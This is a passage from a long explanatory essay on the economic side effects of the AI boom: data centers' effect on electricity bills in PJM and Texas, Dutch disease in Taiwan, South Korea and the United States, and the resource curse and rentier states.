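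The cost also depends on where companies build power plants. If they can build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase falls from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, mostly because wholesale prices rise less. Location matters even more for whether the grid can serve a data center. Zhou and colleagues added 5 gigawatts of demand near Houston without any new plants or lines, and the grid failed to deliver about 35 gigawatt-hours over the season. The same demand at Childress, in the Texas Panhandle, left a shortfall more than 500 times as large.

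These results assume that all the announced demand appears, but developers often announce projects they never build. Lower demand would not reduce the cost in proportion, since with a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase is still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it.

The question of who pays has also delayed new supply in PJM. PJM planned to start a "backstop" purchase of extra capacity on September 30, 2026, to fill the gap left by its auctions. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

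### Sharing fixed costs among more customers

A data center can lower household bills because a utility has to pay for its poles, wires and substations however much electricity customers use. If it can sell more electricity over the same wires, each kilowatt-hour has to cover less of that cost. Nationally, growth in demand has tended to go along with lower prices for this reason, according to Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group. They attribute the recent price increases to several causes that vary by region, including volatile gas prices, grid spending, storm repairs and wildfire prevention.

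Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, turn this into a condition. With spare capacity, new demand lowers the average price if

average retail price > cost of generating one more kilowatt-hour

In the Northeast between 2014 and 2016, the average retail price was above 10 cents and the wholesale price about 4 cents, so the condition held easily. When the system needs new plants, the condition becomes

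average retail price > cost of generating one more kilowatt-hour + cost of new capacity per kilowatt-hour

The second cost includes the required reserve and is net of any fuel savings from the new plant. Watten and colleagues estimate it at less than 4 cents for a new gas plant, even after a 60 percent rise in construction costs. Adding 4 cents for generation gives less than 8 cents, which is below the average retail price. But this result assumes that utilities can build the plants and that the new demand does not raise the price of electricity from existing ones. Neither assumption has held in PJM since 2025.

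### The same data center with spare and scarce capacity

An invented example shows how the effects combine. A utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. It buys energy and capacity in the wholesale market and charges everyone the same average price. Then a data center opens. It runs around the clock, uses 1 million megawatt-hours a year and requires 125 megawatts of capacity. The utility spends $10 million a year on new lines for it.

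With spare capacity, the capacity price stays at $20,000 per megawatt per year and the energy price rises from $40 to $41 per megawatt-hour. With scarce capacity, the capacity price triples to $60,000 and the energy price rises to $44.

| | Before | Spare capacity | Scarce capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wires and other fixed costs | $560 million | $570 million | $570 million |
| Capacity | $40 million | $42.5 million | $127.5 million |
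| Energy | $400 million | $451 million | $484 million |
| Total cost | $1,000 million | $1,063.5 million | $1,181.5 million |
| Sales, megawatt-hours | 10 million | 11 million | 11 million |
| Average price per megawatt-hour | $100 | $96.68 | $107.41 |
| Yearly bill for a home using 10 megawatt-hours | $1,000 | $967 | $1,074 |

When the utility has spare capacity, the household saves $33 a year because the data center adds $63.5 million to the utility's costs and pays about $97 million toward them. When capacity is scarce, the household pays $74 more a year because the data center adds $181.5 million and pays only about $107 million.

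Of that $181.5 million, $120 million comes from higher prices for energy and capacity that existing customers were already buying. A utility that owned its plants and charged customers only what those plants cost would avoid most of that increase. The same data center may therefore raise bills in a state where utilities depend on the wholesale market and lower them in a state where utilities own their plants.

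The price the data center pays can also reverse the result. Large users usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households. Suppose there is spare capacity, but the data center has negotiated a price of $60 per megawatt-hour. It then pays $60 million, slightly less than the $63.5 million it adds in costs, and the household's bill rises by $3.50 instead of falling by $33. When capacity is scarce, the data center would have to pay $181.50 per megawatt-hour to leave everyone else's bills unchanged. Large-load tariffs, which set separate prices and contract terms for very big users, are meant to close such gaps.

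### What happened to retail prices

Watten and colleagues tested whether data centers had lowered bills. They compared average residential electricity prices in 48 states from 2015 to 2024. Companies may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, so the researchers used an instrument, as Alvarez and colleagues did for counties. Their instrument was the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. Fiber-optic cables often run along these highways, and data centers are built near the cables, but the plan should not otherwise affect electricity prices.

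They conclude that data centers lowered residential electricity prices by about 6 percent for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. To get this figure, they multiply the estimated effect, a 3.5 percent fall in price for each one-unit rise in data center capacity, by the 1.6-unit growth in capacity in the average customer's state. Capacity is measured on a scale much like a natural logarithm.

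There are good reasons to treat the 6 percent as an upper estimate. The 3.5 percent comes from the full period, 2015 to 2024. When Watten and colleagues use only 2019 to 2024, the effect is 1.7 percent, which would imply a fall of about 3 percent. The instrument is also weak in the full sample, meaning that it predicts the location of data centers poorly. Its F statistic, which measures this strength, is 7.9 for the full period and 21.6 for the shorter one, and researchers usually want at least 10. For the full period, a test designed for weak instruments still rules out a price increase, but the fall could be anywhere from 1.4 to 12.1 percent per unit.

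Besides being a weak instrument, a state's highway plan never changes, so the method cannot fully remove permanent differences between states. It compares states within a region and adjusts for population and economic output. But states with long highways also tend to be large and thinly populated, which could affect the cost of their grids in other ways. When the researchers look at year-to-year changes instead, the effect is zero, and they suggest that savings take time to appear. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which profit from selling more power. That is a reason to check the assumptions carefully, but it does not make the result wrong.

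Using county data and the same method they used for local jobs, Alvarez and colleagues find, by contrast, that data center growth raised electricity prices between 1995 and 2020. Their coefficient is 0.009 for a roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's data center revenue.

The size of this effect is hard to interpret because the paper seems to mislabel its units. It reports the effect as a percentage change, which would make it 0.9 percent. But then the average county's price would have risen only 3.8 percent over 25 years, while US electricity prices rose by about half, or nearly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The figures look more like dollars per kilowatt-hour, which would make the effect almost a full cent. In either unit, the estimate falls from 0.009 to 0.001 and loses statistical significance when the researchers compare counties only with others in the same state.

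Virginia shows why simple comparisons have persuaded people on both sides. Data centers use more than a fifth of the state's electricity, yet its prices rose at about the average rate through 2024. Its residential prices rose about 3 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, compared with roughly 6.5 percent nationally, according to Axios' *Virginia's electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). But those figures end just before the first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025.

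### How far the studies can be reconciled

| Study | Period and place | Price measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 48 states, 2015–2024 | Average residential price | About 6% lower by 2024, or 3% using the later estimate |
| Alvarez and colleagues | US counties, 1995–2020 | Average price for all customers | Higher, but no clear effect within states |
| Kay and colleagues | Model of US markets to 2025 | Wholesale energy | 6.9% higher |
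| PJM's market monitor | PJM, 2025/26–2028/29 | Capacity | $29.4 billion in added cost |
| Zhou and colleagues | Model of Texas in 2030 | Residential cost in summer | 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour higher |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. The retail studies end by 2024, when PJM's capacity price was still low, as Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, pointed out in a discussion published by Brookings (2026). PJM's wholesale prices were flat after inflation from 2001 to 2024, but doubled between January 2025 and January 2026. Studies that end in 2024 can therefore be accurate for the years they cover but provide little evidence about bills in 2026.

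The studies also measure different prices. Data centers can raise the wholesale price while lowering the retail price, if sharing fixed costs saves customers more than the wholesale increase adds. Kay and colleagues estimate only the effect on wholesale energy, and note that fixed costs could rise or fall. The 6.9 percent increase they estimate is therefore consistent with a fall in retail prices, and it does not measure how much any household's bill has changed.

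Comparisons between places also miss costs that fall equally on the places compared, which is a particular problem for diffuse costs. If a data center in Virginia raises prices equally in Virginia and Ohio, comparing the two states shows no effect. The same is true of two counties with the same utility, which may explain why the result of Alvarez and colleagues disappears within states. Watten and colleagues found no statistically significant effects on neighboring states, but their instrument was far too weak for that test. They also expect any effect on the national price of natural gas to be small and leave it out. Models such as that of Kay and colleagues can include costs that spread across regions, but their results depend on assumptions about how power plants and markets behave.

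Spare capacity probably explains most of the remaining difference. The years before 2025 followed a long period of flat demand, so many utilities had the capacity to sell more electricity. Since then, demand has grown faster than supply in PJM. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and delays to federal permits could reverse their result. Data centers that never open could also reverse it, because customers would still have to pay for the plants and lines that utilities had built to serve those data centers.

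Through 2024, data centers probably had little effect on the average American's electricity price, and may have lowered it slightly. Since June 2025, they have added billions of dollars a year to costs in PJM, where about a fifth of Americans live. The Texas results show that this could happen elsewhere if demand outruns supply, but not that it already has. It remains unproven that households nationwide are paying for AI through their electricity bills.

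### Costs beyond the electricity bill

Businesses pay for electricity too, and some pass the cost on in their prices. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimates that data centers could add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to consumer price inflation in 2030 through household electricity alone. For a household that spends $80,000 a year, that is $32 to $104. If wind and solar power grow more slowly than expected, the effect could nearly double.

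Pollution from power plants reaches more people than any utility's charges do. In the March version of their paper, Kay and colleagues found that data centers shift production toward more expensive power plants and, in many cases, dirtier ones. Fine particles and other pollutants can harm people hundreds of miles downwind, and greenhouse gases affect the whole world. Some plant owners have to buy permits for their emissions, which raises the price of electricity. Where no such charge exists, neither the plant owner nor the data center pays for the damage. Data centers can therefore harm a household even if they lower its electricity bill.

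Data centers can also raise household costs through the price of memory chips, regardless of where people live. Data center operators and electronics makers compete for chips from the same few manufacturers, and new chip factories take years to build. This helps explain the rise in electronics prices that the New York Fed found. Unlike electricity customers, people can put off buying a new laptop, but no regulator decides how much of the increase laptop buyers should pay.

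## Dutch disease: how one boom can shrink other industries

The AI boom can also affect people through their employers. A factory pays for electricity and memory chips too, and it may need the same electricians, transformers and loans as a data center. If the factory shrinks or never opens because a data center got them first, the boom leaves people with fewer jobs or lower pay. Economists call it *crowding out* when investment or production doesn't happen because a boom has taken the money, workers or materials it needed.

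The best-known case began in the Netherlands, where drillers discovered the huge Groningen gas field in 1959. Gas exports brought in foreign money, which pushed the guilder up sharply and made other Dutch exports harder to sell. If a Dutch factory charged 1,000 guilders for a machine and the guilder rose from 30 to 40 US cents, an American buyer would have to pay $400 instead of $300. Manufacturing declined, and in 1977 The Economist named the pattern "Dutch disease", as Menon and Rodgers (2026) recount in *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse*.

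### The Corden and Neary model

The standard explanation comes from *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982). It models a country with three industries: energy, manufacturing and services. Energy and manufactured goods trade at world prices, which the country is too small to influence. Services such as haircuts and restaurant meals must be produced locally, so their prices depend on local supply and demand. In the simplest version, all three industries hire from the same pool of workers, but each has its own buildings and machines. Then the energy industry suddenly becomes more productive.

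Energy companies can now afford higher wages, which draw workers away from manufacturing and services. Corden and Neary call this the *resource movement effect*. Manufacturing shrinks because it has fewer workers.

The boom also makes the country richer, and people spend some of the extra income. This is the *spending effect*. People can import more manufactured goods at the world price, but haircuts have to be supplied locally, so the price of haircuts rises and hairdressers can pay more to attract workers. Manufacturers have to match those wages but cannot raise their prices, because their customers can buy from abroad.

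The price of services relative to traded goods is the *real exchange rate*. It can rise because the currency gains value or because local wages and prices go up. Either way, manufacturers' costs rise relative to what they can charge. Corden and Neary regard the rise in the real exchange rate as a symptom of the economy's adjustment to the boom, although people often blame it as a separate cause.

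### An example with 100 workers

Suppose that a country has 100 workers, and that in each industry

output = productivity × √workers

An industry therefore needs four times as many workers to double its output. Employers keep hiring until one more worker would add less than the wage. With this formula, the number of workers an industry wants is proportional to

(price × productivity ÷ wage)²

and wages always take half of its revenue. People spend half their income on services. Before the boom, energy employs 10 workers, manufacturing 40 and services 50. Then energy's productivity doubles.

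| | Before the boom | Workers move, price of services fixed | Price of services adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy workers | 10 | 31 | 25 |
| Manufacturing workers | 40 | 31 | 25 |
| Service workers | 50 | 38 | 50 |
| Wage | 100 | 114 | 126 |
| Price of services | 100 | 100 | 126 |
| Manufacturing output | 100 | 88 | 79 |

At the old wage, energy companies would want 40 workers instead of 10. Employers would then want 130 workers in total, but there are only 100, so the wage rises 14 percent, at which point employers want only 100. Manufacturing loses 9 workers at this stage.

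People now have more income, but fewer workers provide services, so the price of services goes up. Service businesses hire until they are back to 50 workers, and manufacturing loses another 6. Manufacturing output and factory owners' profits both end up 21 percent lower.

The country as a whole is better off, because its income measured in traded goods has risen by 26 percent. A worker can buy as many services as before and 26 percent more manufactured goods. Corden and Neary assume full employment and undistorted markets, so in their model a boom always raises what the country can afford. The boom becomes a "disease" if the lost industries had benefits that their owners did not count, such as skills that factories build up through production. A country may also be unable to rebuild those industries when the boom ends.

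Workers do not always gain from a boom. If the booming industry hires few people, it does little to raise wages directly, and most of the effect comes from spending the income it generates. The price of services can then rise faster than wages. Corden and Neary thought North Sea oil affected Britain's economy mainly through this spending.

Manufacturing does not always shrink. In a second version of the model, capital, such as buildings and machines, can also move between manufacturing and services. When energy companies hire workers away, these two industries have more capital per worker, which favors whichever uses capital more heavily. If that is manufacturing, the resource movement effect makes it grow and services shrink, although the spending effect still works against manufacturing. When capital can move among all three industries, Corden and Neary find only a weak presumption that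 manufacturing will decline.

### What AI competes for

Corden and Neary wrote that their analysis applies equally to booms unrelated to extraction, and mentioned advanced industries displacing older ones in Ireland, Japan and Switzerland. For a boom to shrink other industries, it has to take something they need and whose supply can't increase quickly. For AI, that means electricians, gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and capital, but not workers in general, because a finished data center employs so few.

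The resource movement effect applies most clearly to electricians and equipment. Training an electrician or expanding a turbine factory takes years, so if a data center outbids a hospital for electricians or equipment, the hospital has to wait. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes how AI demand spread over three years from Nvidia's chips to data centers and then to electrical, grid and power generation equipment.

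Grid connections differ because utilities do not simply sell them to the highest bidder. A factory behind several data centers in the queue may pay the normal price but wait years longer to connect. That delay would not show up in wages and prices, the only channels through which a boom affects other industries in the model.

Capital fits Corden and Neary's model less well because they assume that it cannot cross borders, while American companies can borrow from investors around the world. Heavy borrowing for AI should therefore raise interest rates less than it would in a closed economy. But even a small increase can hurt homebuilders more than AI companies, as Torsten Slok argues. The Economist's *How America's AI boom drives growth* (2025) attributes the difference to the large returns that AI companies expect.

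The spending effect depends on who receives the income. Corden and Neary point out that it is weaker when foreign investors pay for a boom and take the profits home. It is also weaker for American data centers, because most of the extra spending goes to imports. American shareholders spend some of their stock market gains, but few of them live near the data centers.

The exchange-rate prediction is the least useful one for the United States. Dutch gas exports brought foreign money in, but American companies send dollars abroad to buy chips, which pushes the dollar down. Foreigners who buy shares in AI companies push it up. *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary*, a critique of the model, also points out that the model contains no currency and seems to exclude large economies without a clear reason.

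### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea are better tests of the whole model because both are fairly small, open economies that export AI hardware. Taiwan's share of world exports of AI-related goods rose from 5.8 percent in 2012 to 10.7 percent in 2024, according to its central bank's *Statement Regarding The Economist's Piece "The Hidden Risks in Taiwan's Boom"*. Chips made up 49.9 percent of South Korea's exports in September 2026, according to Li and Li (2026) in the Global Times article *韩国半导体热潮背后浮现“冷焦虑”*.

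In both Taiwan and South Korea, parts of the economy are growing while others shrink. Taiwan's economy grew by almost 15 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but most of its workers are outside the technology industry and earn less than $1,500 a month, according to an economist quoted in *Silicon riches, salary struggles*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. In the city of Taichung, once a center for machine tools, many small manufacturers have closed or put workers on unpaid leave. In South Korea, car exports fell by 3.8 percent in the first nine months of 2026 and general machinery exports by 1.5 percent. Factory output at small and medium-sized companies fell by 0.8 percent in the first eight months, while large companies' output grew by 2.9 percent.

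These figures do not show that chips caused the other industries' troubles. Corden and Neary define decline by comparison with what would have happened without the boom, and Korean carmakers and Taiwanese toolmakers have other problems. Li and Li mention Chinese competition, American tariffs and a worldwide glut of petrochemicals, and a toolmaker in Taichung also blames tariffs.

Long-run changes in industries' shares of production are even harder to interpret. Electronics grew from 25.7 percent of Taiwan's factory production in 1998 to 41.8 percent in 2024, while textiles fell from 5.4 to 1.4 percent. An industry's share can fall because another grows faster, and most of this period came before the AI boom.

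In South Korea, the chip makers' income does not seem to have produced a strong spending effect so far. If Dutch disease were the main cause of weakness in other industries, restaurants, shops and builders should be doing well while other exporters struggle. Instead, economists warn that construction, retail, services and small businesses are falling behind (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea's AI chip boom is a 'serious concern'*). In the third quarter of 2026, the economy grew by 1 percent but private consumption fell by 0.2 percent, according to *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报* (Feng, 2026), an article on the risks of relying on chip exports.

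There is also little sign of a large resource movement effect. Chip plants rely on expensive machines and relatively few workers. In the model, the booming industry hurts others by bidding up wages, but the head of a government-funded Korean research institute told the New York Times that people outside the AI industry can face higher costs and stagnant real wages. Stagnant wages suggest weak demand or a boom with little connection to the rest of the economy.

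South Korea's clearest problem is its dependence on one product. If American technology companies slow their AI spending in 2027, South Korea's chip exports could be $50 billion to $100 billion lower than forecast, according to Bank of Korea estimates that Feng cites. In the bank's pessimistic scenario, where chip prices fall by 10 percent, economic growth would be about 0.4 percentage points lower. Such a slump would hurt the country even if no workers had left other industries because of the boom.

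### The dispute over Taiwan's currency

The model also predicts a real appreciation, but the evidence is mixed. In mid-2026, *How the AI chip boom made South Korea a victim* (Spiro, 2026) described a struggling Korean currency and foreign investors pulling out despite the boom. The Star called both countries' currencies weak even after their governments intervened to support them. In September, Semafor's *Asian currencies boosted by AI exports* (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs finding that the currencies of South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia had outperformed those of countries less exposed to AI spending, as manufacturers converted their dollar earnings. These reports are compatible if AI exports helped the currencies while the Iran war and investors' withdrawals pushed them down.

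In November 2025, The Economist argued that Taiwan had avoided Dutch disease at consumers' expense. In its view, the central bank had held down the New Taiwan dollar for decades to protect exporters, including the low-tech companies that provide about 70 percent of factory jobs. Based on the price of a Big Mac, it calculated that the currency was 55 percent undervalued against the US dollar. A cheap currency makes imported food and fuel more expensive, so consumers in effect pay to keep exporters competitive. The Economist called this the "Formosan flu".

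Corden and Neary mention such a policy, which they call "exchange-rate protection", but do not analyze it. If The Economist is right, the policy replaces a concentrated loss to exporters outside the technology industry with a diffuse cost to anyone who buys imports.

Taiwan's central bank denies holding the currency down and says that its value depends mainly on financial flows rather than trade. The bank's best evidence is that it sold about $32 billion of foreign currency from 2022 to 2024, which would have supported the New Taiwan dollar. The currency was also 3 percent stronger against the US dollar in the first eleven months of 2025 than a year earlier, while exports grew by 34.1 percent. But these figures cover only recent years. In 2020, the bank bought $39.1 billion of foreign currency, and its reserves grew from $90 billion in 1998 to $577 billion in 2024. It attributes that growth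 to investment income and to purchases meant to steady the currency.

The bank also cites Taiwan's low prices, about 44 percent of the American level in 2025, as proof of strong purchasing power. The same figure could support The Economist's argument, because a country with such successful exporters should have expensive services. In South Korea, where income per person is slightly lower than in Taiwan, prices are about 55 percent of the American level. Taiwan's low prices suggest that it has not had the large real appreciation that the model predicts, though they do not prove that the bank caused them.

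In the Taipei Times, Dino Wei, who works in information technology, gave a different reason for rejecting the diagnosis. Chip makers import much of their equipment and materials, so a dollar of chip exports raises the currency less than a dollar of gas exports. Wei also argues that the New Taiwan dollar moves with the money of foreign investors, who hold more than $720 billion of shares in the chip maker TSMC. Wei is right about imports, but their effect is limited. Value added in Taiwan's electronics industry rose from 26.4 percent of production in 2012 to 48.1 percent in 2024, so nearly half of the money stays in Taiwan as wages, profits, depreciation and taxes.

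Wei regards the gap between technology and everything else as the real problem. In June 2026, Taiwan's central bank warned of an economy in which "the wealthy thrive" and "the low-income group struggles". That same month it played down fears of unbalanced growth, saying that exports from traditional industries were beginning to recover, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's central bank downplays unbalanced economic growth fears* (2026). If chips were the main thing holding those industries back, it would be hard to explain why they are recovering while chip exports are still booming.

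### Crowding out in the United States

Slok's claim that the United States has Dutch disease is mainly about crowding out. West (2026) likewise warned the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that AI is pulling capital away from manufacturing and other industries, and noted that small businesses were already scaling back their investment plans.

In August 2026, the Goldman Sachs economists Rindels and Mericle estimated how much the boom crowds out. They identified three ways it happens, according to Axios:

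- Technology companies and their customers cut other technology spending to pay for AI.
- Builders move to data centers, where gross margins are more than twice as high as on non-tech projects.
- AI companies borrow so much that other companies have to pay higher interest rates.

Rindels and Mericle estimated that corporate borrowing costs rose by only 0.05 percentage points, so a company with a $10 million loan would pay $5,000 more a year. The increase may have reduced other investment by about $10 billion, or less than 2 cents for every dollar invested in AI. The economists concluded that people exaggerate both how much AI adds to economic growth and how much other activity it crowds out.

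The $10 billion covers only the effect of higher borrowing costs. Competition for builders could matter more, and at first sight the construction figures support this. While companies rushed to build data centers, spending on new factories fell by 20 percent and inflation-adjusted spending on offices reached its lowest level in 15 years, according to Advisor Perspectives. Furman also found that nonresidential construction has shrunk outside data centers and power.

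But each kind of construction also had its own problems. Homebuilding has been weak since the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates to fight inflation in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Many companies need less office space because their employees work partly from home. Factory construction had soared after Congress approved large subsidies for chip and clean energy plants in 2022, and it was likely to fall as companies finished those projects. Tariffs have raised the price of steel and machinery.

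Higher pay for electricians would be better evidence of competition for workers than a fall in other building, since weak demand for factories could also cause that fall but should push wages down. Smith found that construction workers' pay has risen faster than prices, and contractors have a strong reason to prefer data centers because the margins are high. So the boom probably displaces some other construction, especially where skilled workers are scarce, but it is much less likely to explain most of the fall.

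The American pattern also differs from the Dutch one in who loses. Dutch gas hurt exporters because they could not raise their prices. The AI boom puts pressure on anyone who needs builders, electrical equipment or loans, including people who want to buy a house. In the original model, local services such as construction can gain from a boom, but in the AI boom one part of the construction industry gains at the expense of the rest.

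### What happened in oil and gas regions

In *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* (2018), the economists Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston used detailed census data on individual factories to study earlier oil and gas booms in American counties. They compared counties with more and less oil and gas in the ground as national booms came and went. The amount underground does not depend on how well a county's factories are doing, so this comparison is fairer than one based on where companies chose to drill.

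Local wages rose during booms, as the model predicts, because too few workers moved in to meet the extra demand. But manufacturing grew as well. Many factories in these counties supplied the drillers, and others sold to local people who now had more money. Factories tended to shrink if they sold to distant customers and had no connection to oil and gas. Corden and Neary's mechanism therefore operated, but in most places other effects outweighed it.

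Appalachia's gas boom raised the region's output much more than its residents' income. The Ohio River Valley Institute's *The Appalachianization of America's Economy* examines 30 counties, home to almost two million people, where companies began fracking for gas after 2008. The counties' GDP grew much faster than the nation's, but they lost jobs and population, and personal income grew at only two-thirds of the national rate. As a share of the counties' GDP, residents' total income fell from 100 percent to 64 percent. The gas industry needed few workers, bought much of its equipment elsewhere and paid most of its profits to distant investors.

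The article explicitly compares the gas boom to data centers, which also cost a lot, employ few people and often belong to companies far away. The comparison is a reasonable warning that GDP can soar while residents earn little more. But the figures are weak evidence that gas harmed other industries. The gas counties were already struggling before 2008 and might have lost even more jobs without the boom, and the article does not compare them with similar counties that had no gas. The institute says only that gas may have crowded out other investment.

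*Echoes of the boom in hydraulic fracturing* (Kolker, Habans and Cowan, 2026) describes another way that investment can fail to bring prosperity. Companies spent more than $100 billion on industrial projects in Louisiana between 2010 and 2023. But fracking produced so much oil that it helped cause the 2014 fall in prices, and the state lost many jobs in drilling and related work. Some industrial areas kept attracting huge projects while the wider region declined. The cause was oversupply rather than Dutch disease, and the same could happen with AI if companies build more computing capacity than they can sell.

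Research abroad also suggests that local suppliers matter. Menon and Rodgers cite a study in Peru that found demand from a gold mine raised employment and real income nearby. They also cite work linking resource booms to net income losses in the United States, but conclude that the resource curse may be less common than economists once believed. The political resource curse, which concerns how governments behave, is a separate issue.

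These cases suggest that a data center's benefit to local industry depends on what it buys nearby. Its most expensive parts are chips, which a rural county does not make. Manufacturers of transformers, turbines and cooling equipment gain, but their factories are often in other states. The supplier effect that Allcott and Keniston found could therefore help American manufacturing as a whole while doing little for a host county. That would fit the finding that data centers bring larger job gains to cities, where contractors and suppliers already are.

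### AI as something other industries use

Oil and gas exports earn money, but they do not make a country's other factories more productive. Selling gas to German households, for example, did not help a Dutch furniture maker produce more furniture. AI is different because furniture makers, hospitals and law firms can use it themselves. If it makes them more productive, they can pay higher wages and compete for workers instead of losing them.

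In the example with 100 workers, suppose the booming industry is AI and its products make factories about 17 percent more productive. Manufacturing then produces as much as it did before the boom, but with 29 workers instead of 40. Without the productivity gain, it would have 25. To keep all 40 workers, manufacturing would have to double its productivity, as the booming industry did. AI could therefore keep factory output from falling even as factory jobs decline.

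Corden and Neary considered the opposite case, in which the booming product is an input other industries need and its price rises. Those industries become less profitable, as if their technology had gotten worse, and manufacturing shrinks even more.

Both effects are now at work. AI may make a company more productive, but the boom may also raise the company's chip and electricity costs. The second effect can be large. In the first half of 2026, the average price of the memory Samsung sold was about 220 percent above the 2025 average, according to Li and Li. Samsung's own phone and device business paid about 211 percent more for mobile memory, and Samsung blamed component costs for that business's lower profits. A phone maker without a chip division would have had the higher costs without the gains from selling memory.

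The harm is easier to see now because input prices have already risen, while Furman still considers the evidence of productivity gains debatable. The balance could change if companies learn to use AI well and suppliers catch up with demand, since the shortages of chips, turbines and electricians come mostly from building quickly, while the productivity gains could last.

Even large gains would not protect every industry. AI is available around the world, so an American manufacturer's foreign competitors can use it too. If they all become equally productive, competition will push down their prices, and customers will get much of the benefit. AI may also let companies employ fewer people. That would relieve the shortage of workers at the center of the Corden and Neary model, but it would give the people who lost their jobs a new reason to resent the boom.

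## The resource curse: when a government needs its citizens less

Dutch disease can occur in a country with an honest and competent government, as it did in the Netherlands. The resource curse is more disputed, and it concerns government as well as growth. According to Menon and Rodgers, the geographer Richard Auty introduced the term in 1993 to describe poor countries with valuable minerals but little lasting growth. Economists now often count Dutch disease as one cause of the curse. The other causes are mostly political, such as corruption, armed conflict and rulers who can ignore the people they govern.

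The political causes of the resource curse raise a different worry about AI than the loss of factory jobs does. If a government could fund itself with income from AI, it might have less reason to listen to people who object to AI.

### How oil money can free a government from its citizens

A *rentier state* is a government that lives on income from a resource and so depends little on taxing its citizens. The economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the idea to Iran in 1970, and political scientists later used it to explain why so many oil-rich countries are dictatorships.

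Citizens of an oil state have less to bargain with because their government depends less on their taxes. Suppose two governments each spend $100 billion a year. One gets $90 billion from taxes and $10 billion from oil, and the other gets $10 billion from taxes and $90 billion from oil. If strikes and tax evasion reduce tax revenue by a tenth, the tax-funded government loses $9 billion and the oil-funded government loses $1 billion.

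People who pay little tax may also care less about how officials spend public money. Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) tested this in an experiment with 1,863 people in a district of Indonesia. Paler encouraged some to think of the district's budget as coming from their taxes, and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group did more to monitor the budget and to oppose the politicians in office. But when people learned how officials were spending the money, the windfall group cared as much about its misuse as the tax group did.

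Rulers with oil money can then buy support with public services and low taxes, or pay for police and soldiers to suppress opposition. Their choice greatly affects citizens' lives. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on AI by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s and later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's ruler needed to win people over because he faced a credible threat of revolt. A ruler with oil income may therefore need taxpayers less but still have reasons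 to keep them content.

### The evidence on growth and democracy

The best-known evidence on growth comes from Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner's *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1995), which compared countries' natural resource exports as a share of GDP in 1971 with their growth through 1989. Countries with larger shares grew more slowly, even after Sachs and Warner adjusted for differences in initial income, trade policy and investment. However, a large share can also be a symptom of a weak economy. Oil exports of $10 billion make up 10 percent of GDP in a $100 billion economy and 50 percent in a $20 billion one. By this measure, a country that failed to develop other industries will look richer in resources than a successful country with the same amount of oil.

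Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compares 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and this was also true outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: governments with oil can keep taxes low while spending generously, they can spend more on security forces, and oil wealth does little to move people into the industrial and service jobs that make it easier to demand a say in government.

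But Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, some from as early as 1800. They examined whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on resources, and whether it fell behind resource-poor countries in the same region. It generally did not, and many of their tests suggested that resources had made countries more democratic.

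Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely, but only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then took control of the oil fields and the income. If Andersen and Ross are right, a resource frees a government from depending on its citizens only if the government itself collects the rent. In the United States, private companies own the AI models and most of the data centers, so the rent reaches the government only through taxes.

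Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik asked why some resource-rich countries prosper and others do not. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), they went back to Sachs and Warner's data, using 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They gave each country an institutional score from 0 to 1, based on the rule of law, corruption, the quality of the bureaucracy, and the risk that the government would seize property or break contracts. Their estimate of how resources affect annual growth, in percentage points, is

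resource exports as a share of national income × (−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional score)

For a country with a resource share of 20 percent and a score of 0.5, this gives

0.20 × (−14.34 + 7.70) ≈ −1.3 percentage points a year

At a score of 0.93 the effect is about zero, and 15 of the 87 countries scored at least that high. Mehlum and colleagues argue that where the law is weak, ambitious people can earn more by grabbing resource money than by running a business. The result calls for some caution because the scores date from the early 1980s, so earlier growth may have improved a country's institutions, rather than the institutions improving growth.

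On this evidence, an old democracy with working courts is unlikely to suffer a national resource curse, but parts of a democracy can still suffer a local one. Menon and Rodgers cite research which found that when the minerals in an area of India unexpectedly become more valuable, voters are more likely to elect criminal politicians, who then commit more crimes in office. A single county can also depend on one industry far more than a whole country does.

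### Loudoun County's budget

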